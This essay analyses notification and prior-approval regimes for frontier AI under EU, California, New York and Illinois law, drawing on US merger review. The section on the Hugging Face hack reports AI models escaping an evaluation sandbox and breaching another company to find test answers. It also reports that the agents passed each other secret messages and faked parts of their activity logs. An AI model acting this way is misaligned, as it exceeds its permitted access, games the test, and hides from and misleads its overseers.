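# After-the-Fact Notification and Prior Approval in the Oversight of AI Training Runs and Deployments

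## What after-the-fact notification and prior approval are, and what lies between them

Governments have two basic ways of overseeing the companies that build advanced AI models. After-the-fact notification lets a company act first and tell an authority afterwards, while prior approval legally forbids the act until the authority agrees to it. Suppose two companies finish training equally capable models on the same day in March. The first, under a notification rule, starts selling its model the next morning and reports it to the authority two weeks later. The second, under an approval rule, submits its test results and has to wait, so if the authority takes until September to agree, customers can't get the model until then. Both authorities may end up with the same information, but only the one with approval power could review it before the public had access to the model.

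The AI laws now in force in the European Union and California rely mainly on notices and reports, while American drug and aircraft regulators require prior approval. Several arrangements lie between the two, and much of the argument over AI policy is about these.

### Training, release and the compute threshold

Each AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguish the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data, from the smaller experiments that may come before it and the fine-tuning that may follow.

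Deployment means putting a model to use. Release makes it available outside the company, either as a service that runs on the company's own computers or as a file that anyone can download. Internal deployment is use within the company, such as when its engineers have the model write code. An update is a later version the developer makes from the same model. A model can matter to a regulator well before release, because its weights are effectively a single computer file that can be stolen. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, points out that a thief who copies that file is in the same position as someone who trained the model, without having paid for the training.

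Rules on advanced AI usually cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the National Law Review.

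Developers can estimate the figure in two ways. For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this method, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

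Both methods work on planned figures as well as on finished runs, which is the main attraction of a compute threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after deployment, so a rule that required proof of dangerous capability would take effect too late. But compute thresholds are imprecise. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, and better algorithms let developers build highly capable models below a fixed threshold. Existing thresholds also leave out the computation that a model uses once it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the current regimes and found none that imposed a duty based on that computation.

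A threshold determines which models a rule covers, but not what their developers must do. A rule with a 10²⁶ threshold could require developers to file a one-page notice, or it could bar them from proceeding until they have a licence.

### The four forms

Before the first AI reporting rules, according to Belfield, governments learnt of a new frontier model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. After-the-fact notification requires companies to tell an authority about a training run, release or incident once it has happened. Accidents and thefts can only be reported afterwards. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, within 15 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

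Advance notice is a duty to tell the authority before acting, without a duty to wait. The EU's rule comes close to this. Under the AI Act's notification clause, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Companies set aside chips long before a large run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start and to notify if the estimate crosses the threshold. The two weeks can therefore begin before training does, and the clause doesn't require the company to wait for a reply.

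The EU rule is awkward to classify, though, because whether a notice comes before or after the fact depends on which act it is measured against. A company that settles its plans on Monday and starts training on Wednesday could notify the following week and still be inside the two-week limit. That notice would come after the start of training but before release, which may be months away.

Under notice with a waiting period, the developer must tell the authority and wait a fixed time, and may then proceed unless the authority has stopped it. Merger control in the United States works this way, and American drug law did at first. The 1938 drug statute gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and a drug the agency had not rejected by then could go on sale, although *Certified Safe* describes the statute as an approval requirement.

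*Certified Safe* defines prior approval as an arrangement in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, "without explicit approval from a regulator", based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Because approval must be explicit, a firm does not gain permission by waiting. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft on this principle, and a manufacturer has no certificate while its application is pending, however long that takes.

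### Timing, silence and the power to stop

Oversight arrangements differ in when the authority learns of an activity, whether the activity may proceed if the authority does not respond, and whether the authority has a stop power, meaning legal authority to block, suspend or reverse an activity. Review "before release" describes only the timing, though people often use the phrase as if it meant that release requires permission.

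| Form | When the authority learns | If the authority says nothing | Stop power |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact notification | After the act | The act stands | Only if another rule supplies one, and then it must undo something |
| Advance notice | Before the act, perhaps only just | The developer proceeds at once | Only if another rule supplies one |
| Notice with a waiting period | A fixed time before the act | The developer proceeds when the time runs out | Needed during the wait; without it the wait is only a delay |
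| Prior approval | Before the act | The developer may not proceed | Refusal comes with the form; withdrawing approval later takes a further power |

The rule on silence matters because agencies run late. When an agency has too much work, a waiting period lets every model through at the deadline, including dangerous ones that should have been stopped (false clearances). If the same agency had to approve each model first, its backlog would hold them all back, and safe models would be stopped or delayed (false blocks).

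A government body's power to stop a training run or deployment is separate from when it learns about it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, sees some of them before release, but it has neither subpoena power nor authority to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web. It can therefore learn about a model early and still be unable to block its release. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government cut off access to models that the company Anthropic had already made available, using export controls that did not depend on any duty to notify.

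### One model, several decisions

A legislature can choose a different form of oversight for each stage: before training, after training, when the company starts using the model internally, at release, and at each later update. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that oversight should cover development, deployment and post-deployment because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly at any of these stages. They also distinguished reporting, which shows the regulator what developers are doing, from licensing, which is one of several ways to make developers comply with a standard.

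Before training, the authority can still prevent the model from being created, but it has only forecasts to go on. In Belfield's outline for this stage, companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually, if risks grow, need approval for particular runs. A separate approval requirement at release would rely on tests of the finished model, so the authority could consider what the model actually does, but it would not address theft of the weights or the company's internal use of the model.

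A company can release a model by publishing its weights or by offering access through an API (a connection to a model that stays on the company's servers). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats permission for each as separate from the other and from permission to train. A regulator with the power to stop a release might accept notice after an API launch, because the company can switch off an API within minutes, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

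Regulators must decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The European Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one life cycle, so for a later version the company must continue to assess risk but does not have to submit a new first notification. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version". The question matters much more under prior approval, because every version that counts as new must wait for its own permission.

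*Certified Safe* describes a scheme that requires approval at nearly every stage. A firm needs authorisation before training above a large compute threshold. While the regulator monitors the run, it and the firm draw up the requirements for legal deployment and the experiments that would show whether the model meets them. The firm runs those experiments after training, and a model that meets the requirements receives a deployment card with conditions that continue after release.

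California combines the forms instead. A company must publish a report when it releases a model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report incidents after they happen. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The law covers a company once it has begun to train a model above the threshold, but later events trigger these duties.

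### Hard cases

California's release report is due "before, or concurrently with" making the model available, in the words of the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A company might publish the report a month ahead, which would look like advance notice, but it can also lawfully publish the report at the same time as the model, leaving the state no time to read it before release. It makes sense to classify a duty by the latest moment at which a developer can lawfully perform it. By that test, the report belongs with after-the-fact notification, even though it need not come after the release.

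A "voluntary" review that no company dares refuse is harder to classify. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and on 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, launched its model GPT-5.6 to a small group only. The broad launch was reportedly cleared on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the programme voluntary "in name only". *Check Before Launch*, from Third Way, another advocacy think tank, makes the opposite complaint, that laboratories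 can walk away from voluntary review at any time.

Both descriptions fit part of the case. No rule forbade OpenAI to release the model, so this was not prior approval as defined here, yet the company held back the broad launch until the government agreed. If the Center for American Progress is right about the motive, the pressure came from a stop power in export law, outside the review. One launch, held back for about twelve days, is weak evidence that no company would ever refuse. Informal pressure also doesn't give a company what a proper approval rule would, such as a published standard to meet and a formal refusal it could challenge in court. Voluntary arrangements look much weaker where the threat is absent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for oversight by contract, accepts that a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw or move the work to another jurisdiction.

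The last case is a compulsory evaluation with a deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI must evaluate the most capable models before public release but may only recommend changes. If CAISI misses a statutory deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty. The developer may also release it after a bad result, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them. This is notice with a waiting period and no power to stop the release, though it is easily mistaken for approval because the evaluation is mandatory and comes first. In its markup of the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology adds that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases.

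Four counts serve to compare the forms:

- what the regulator learns while it can still act;
- what the rule chills, whether development, release or candour towards the authority;
- how developers can stay outside the rule;
- what the agency must be able to do for the rule to work.

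## What AI developers must now report, and when

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created the first US requirement to report frontier training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and what happened when testers tried to make a model behave dangerously.

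Commerce proposed the detailed rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above the threshold that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, and could have trained the model in the meantime. Most runs would have been reported in advance, though a company that planned and started a run between two quarterly filings could have reported it after it began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Congress hasn't passed a replacement, and none of the state laws that followed requires developers to report their training plans.

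### The European Union

Europe's two-week notification rule comes closest to what the American order was meant to do, since the deadline can fall before training begins. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the 10²⁵ threshold. The company may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, so a company can't avoid the classification by failing to notify.

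Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the Commission's unit for general-purpose models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

The specific deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to make a first report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. An update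 is due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out. The Act still binds it, but it has to show compliance some other way.

Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and documents its tests and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version in the meantime. Because the office isn't guaranteed time to read the report before release, this is after-the-fact notification, like California's release report. A company generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

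The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can stop a model whether or not the company has notified it, but this power does not by itself delay a release. A company that has notified on time can release its model the next day, and the Commission then has to justify intervening while people are using the model.

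### California

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. These definitions come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

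Large and smaller developers must both provide the release report. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Most of that would appear on a product page anyway. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

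The law's central requirement is the framework, which each large developer must write, publish and follow. It must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days.

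The incident rule requires actual harm in three of its four categories of "critical safety incident." Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

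A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the office's form, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally.

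Large developers' internal-use summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly a company must assess that risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a reporting duty gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The duty to follow a published framework limits this somewhat, since the framework must cover internal use, but the company decides how much to commit to in it.

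The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face this fine. Nothing in SB 53 allows the state to delay, suspend or withdraw a model.

### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed close relatives of the California law, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of all three. They share the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue line, and a model trained with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has duties in Europe and none under these state laws. (Developers also have ways to stay below a threshold, which a later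 section covers.)

New York first passed its RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Hochul signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident but cuts the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The clock can start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules, including ones that call for more information after an incident. The office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the company only has to choose another reasonable schedule and tell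 the state. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and must be renewed every two years. It doesn't have to describe any model, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the office to approve it. The requirement therefore resembles a licence but is best understood as registration, a kind of advance notice that the company exists. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus whatever the company owes towards the office's running costs.

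The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopts the same mechanism, with yearly renewal. It sets the same fines as New York's law and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The main addition in Illinois is an annual audit. Large developers must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety, give it the unredacted versions of what they publish, and post its report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, but does not have to assess the quality of that framework.

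According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028. During 2027, large developers must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. In practice they will already have one, because California requires it.

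Other states may follow. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* suggests that companies may treat the three laws as a national standard while Congress decides what to do, and cites as a sign of this a voluntary industry framework designed to match all three.

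The table places each duty by the latest moment at which a company can lawfully perform it.

| Regime and duty | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Stop power | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 and 2024 proposal (revoked): current and planned training runs | Each quarter, looking six months ahead | Commerce Department | Never took effect | None | Advance notice for most runs |
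| EU: model meets 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after meeting the threshold or knowing it will | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Usually advance notice of release, sometimes of training |
| EU: serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, national authorities | As above | As above | After-the-fact notification |
| EU Code: Model Report | Release, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office | None for breach of the Code itself | As above, under the Act | After-the-fact notification |
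| California: release report | At release | The public | $1 million per violation | None | After-the-fact notification |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | OES; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation | None | After-the-fact notification |
| California: internal-use summaries | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | OES | $1 million per violation | None | After-the-fact notification |
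| New York and Illinois, from 2027: disclosure statement | Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state | State office or agency | $1,000 a day, plus fees owed | None | Advance notice, about the company only |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027: release report | At release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million | None | After-the-fact notification |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027: critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State office; in Illinois also the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | None | After-the-fact notification |
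| Illinois, from 2028: audit report | 30 days after the company receives it | The public, state agency, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | None | After-the-fact notification |

None of these duties is notice with a waiting period, and none is prior approval.

### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 has a track record, and it is a short one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had placed the model in its high-risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

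According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said in the safety report it published with the model that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

When Fortune asked the California Attorney General's office about the matter, a representative said the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". At that point it was unclear whether the state would investigate.

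I don't mean to suggest the allegation is weak; the difficulty is in what a court would have to decide.

SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework, so the case depends on the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise. OpenAI had published a framework voluntarily before SB 53 existed, and critics could already accuse it of breaking its promises, but now it can also be fined for breaking them.

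### The Hugging Face hack

A much larger test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked another company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

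Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The official's conclusion is defensible on the text of the law. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is probably too broad, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Arnold and Llerena point out that this one was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed setting, and nobody seems to have planned for an attack on a real company. They think the main obstacle is the requirement that an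 incident show materially increased catastrophic risk, and they also doubt whether the models' conduct counts as deception. A later investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, is relevant to that doubt because it found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the test is circular. A company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or signalled a greater risk, until someone has investigated it, and the point of a report is to prompt that investigation. They want developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, whether or not anyone has been harmed. But an OES spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. A very low bar could indeed overwhelm a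 small office with trivial reports, but an AI model breaking into another company without instructions is not trivial.

The New York and Illinois laws would not have made the incident reportable, because they use the same definition and only shorten the deadline. A similar attack would probably be reportable under the European Code, at least for a company that has signed it, because the Code's five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured.

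Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from information the companies chose to share. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. Mission Local also lists later disclosures of unauthorised access by agents from Anthropic and Meta, and a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

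Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and nobody can now check how the state would have applied it. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, has also moved towards supporting stricter rules. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One industry executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such monitoring could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

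### What remains confidential

The public cannot easily tell how many reports California has received. Developers and members of the public file them through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from employees. Cal OES must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, with the first report due in January 2027. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

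Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In Illinois the auditor will see unredacted documents, but the company sends the state a redacted copy of the audit.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. The limits on sharing within government are harder to justify. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but their sharing clauses don't mention the internal-use summaries. New York's clause covers both. Arnold and Llerena argue that these summaries may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that they are much less useful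 if they stay in a state agency. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement.

### Evidence without a standard

The best argument for these laws is that they produce the evidence that later, stricter rules would need. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They propose letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The approach and the name "trust but verify" come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned.

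So far California relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires no audits and gives OES no power to inspect a company or demand further details about an incident. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but accept that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined OES, which may give their report some influence over how the state implements the law.

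The law produced no report on the Hugging Face hack, the kind of event policymakers would want to study, and this counts against the evidence argument in its present form. But the fault is in the definition, which a legislature could fix while keeping notification.

A deeper objection is that the laws set no standard for what is safe enough. When the California bill was before the State Assembly, the Assembly's analysts acknowledged that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the duty was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company could comply in full by setting a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, releasing every model below it and reporting all this accurately, and Illinois's auditors would have no grounds to object. Companies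 also write their own criteria for acceptable risk under the European Code, but the Commission can evaluate a model and demand better safeguards if it finds serious grounds for concern.

Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows what the right standard would be, and that a bad one could lock in testing methods that soon go out of date. That is a fair reason to delay a detailed technical standard, but a weaker reason to leave the authorities without emergency powers. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 creates no dedicated regulator and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a government which learns of an imminent catastrophe through a transparency law also needs legal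 authority to respond. If OES received such a warning, it could forward the report to the federal government, but SB 53 would not let it order the company to stop.

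## Advance notice with a waiting period: merger control

American merger law gives the authorities time to examine a plan before anyone carries it out and a way to stop it, both of which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks under SB 53. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Congress created this system in the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, after decades in which the government mostly had to sue over mergers that had already happened.

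### Suing over completed mergers

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but it did not originally require companies to announce their plans. The two agencies that enforce it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had to find out about mergers from the press. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that "if the Wall Street Journal missed one, so well may the FTC", a remark the economist Thomas Wollmann quotes in *How to Get Away with Merger*.

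Some companies exploited this with "midnight mergers". William Baer, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, described "strong incentives for speedily and surreptitiously consummating suspect mergers" and then dragging out the lawsuit. By the time a court ruled, the two businesses were hard to separate, and a 1976 House report warned that the government would probably win only a partial or "token" break-up (Cernak 2020, *Unwinding Consummated Mergers*).

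The best-known example is El Paso Natural Gas's takeover of the Pacific Northwest Pipeline Corporation. El Paso bought the pipeline company's stock first, and the government sued on 22 July 1957. Sixteen days later, according to the US Supreme Court, El Paso applied to the Federal Power Commission for authority to acquire the assets too. In 1964 the Supreme Court held the merger unlawful and told the lower court to order a break-up "without delay". The government and El Paso instead negotiated a settlement, which the Court threw out in 1967, and the dispute returned to the Court two years later in *Utah Public Service Commission v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1969). A federal court in Colorado issued a divestiture decree in *United States of America v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972), and the same court's 1975 order shows that the companies were still asking to change it. The challenge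 lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

The government knew about the El Paso deal and sued almost at once, so this was not a midnight merger, but the companies could combine while the case went on. The example therefore supports a waiting period more than it supports notice. It also shows that delay can hurt the company, since Baer's retrospective for the FTC includes a lament about the time El Paso's executives lost to the case.

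Completed mergers remain harder to challenge. In 2012 an FTC commissioner counted the agency's challenges under its chairman at the time. Four of the nine challenges to completed mergers had led to litigation (44%), compared with six of the 39 challenges to mergers that had not yet closed (15%). The commissioner's view was that companies fight harder when they have more to lose, and undoing a merger costs more than abandoning a plan.

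### A filing, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer agrees to buy a competitor for $400 million. The companies first check whether they must report the deal. The basic threshold is now about $134 million and rises with national income, although some larger deals are exempt because of the parties' size or the type of transaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites an FTC analysis suggesting that only 15–20% of American deals are reportable.

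Both companies then send both agencies a form with information about the deal, their businesses and their industry. The agencies generally can't disclose what they receive. If the deal raises concerns, the agencies agree which of them will investigate.

The 30-day wait begins once the filing is complete, so if the companies file on 10 March, it runs until 9 April. Cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales have a 15-day wait. The companies can ask for "early termination", which lets them close sooner if the agencies see no problem.

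To keep the deal on hold, the investigating agency must issue a "second request" for documents and data before the period runs out. The companies then can't close until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. If our manufacturer and its competitor take until 1 September to comply, the agency has until 1 October. The companies and the agency can also agree to a longer wait. The length of a serious review therefore depends partly on how fast the companies produce their documents, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

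If the agency does nothing by the final deadline, the companies may merge. The agency can still sue later, although it rarely does.

An agency that objects can negotiate changes to the deal or try to persuade a federal judge to grant a preliminary injunction, which keeps the companies apart while the case proceeds. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, the only other company with ongoing clinical trials of a particular heart device. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the court granted an injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC also sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. It lost, but the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of a competing business. Under prior approval, the FTC could have refused permission in both cases,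 and the companies would have had to go to court to contest the refusal.

Violating the waiting period itself carried a penalty of up to $53,088 a day in 2025. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily business before the period ended.

### How often the agencies intervene

Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The FTC counts 1,944 after excluding incomplete filings and others that could not lead to a second request.

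| Stage, fiscal year 2025 | Deals | Share of 1,944 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

The last share is approximate because some of those deals may have been filed in an earlier year. The agencies took 18 actions in all, two of them against deals that had not gone through HSR. Five went to litigation, five ended in settlements without litigation, and in the other eight the companies dropped or restructured the deal after the agency raised concerns.

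About 90% of reported deals therefore went ahead without even an initial investigation. These figures can't show whether the system puts thousands of harmless deals through pointless paperwork or whether companies rarely propose mergers they expect the government to block.

A waiting period can delay safe deals even when nobody objects. In 2016, the agencies granted 80% of requests to end the waiting period early, but they suspended the practice in February 2021 and granted none in fiscal year 2023. During the suspension, a company with an obviously harmless deal usually had to wait the full 30 days. After resuming the practice, the agencies granted 265 of 911 requests in 2025.

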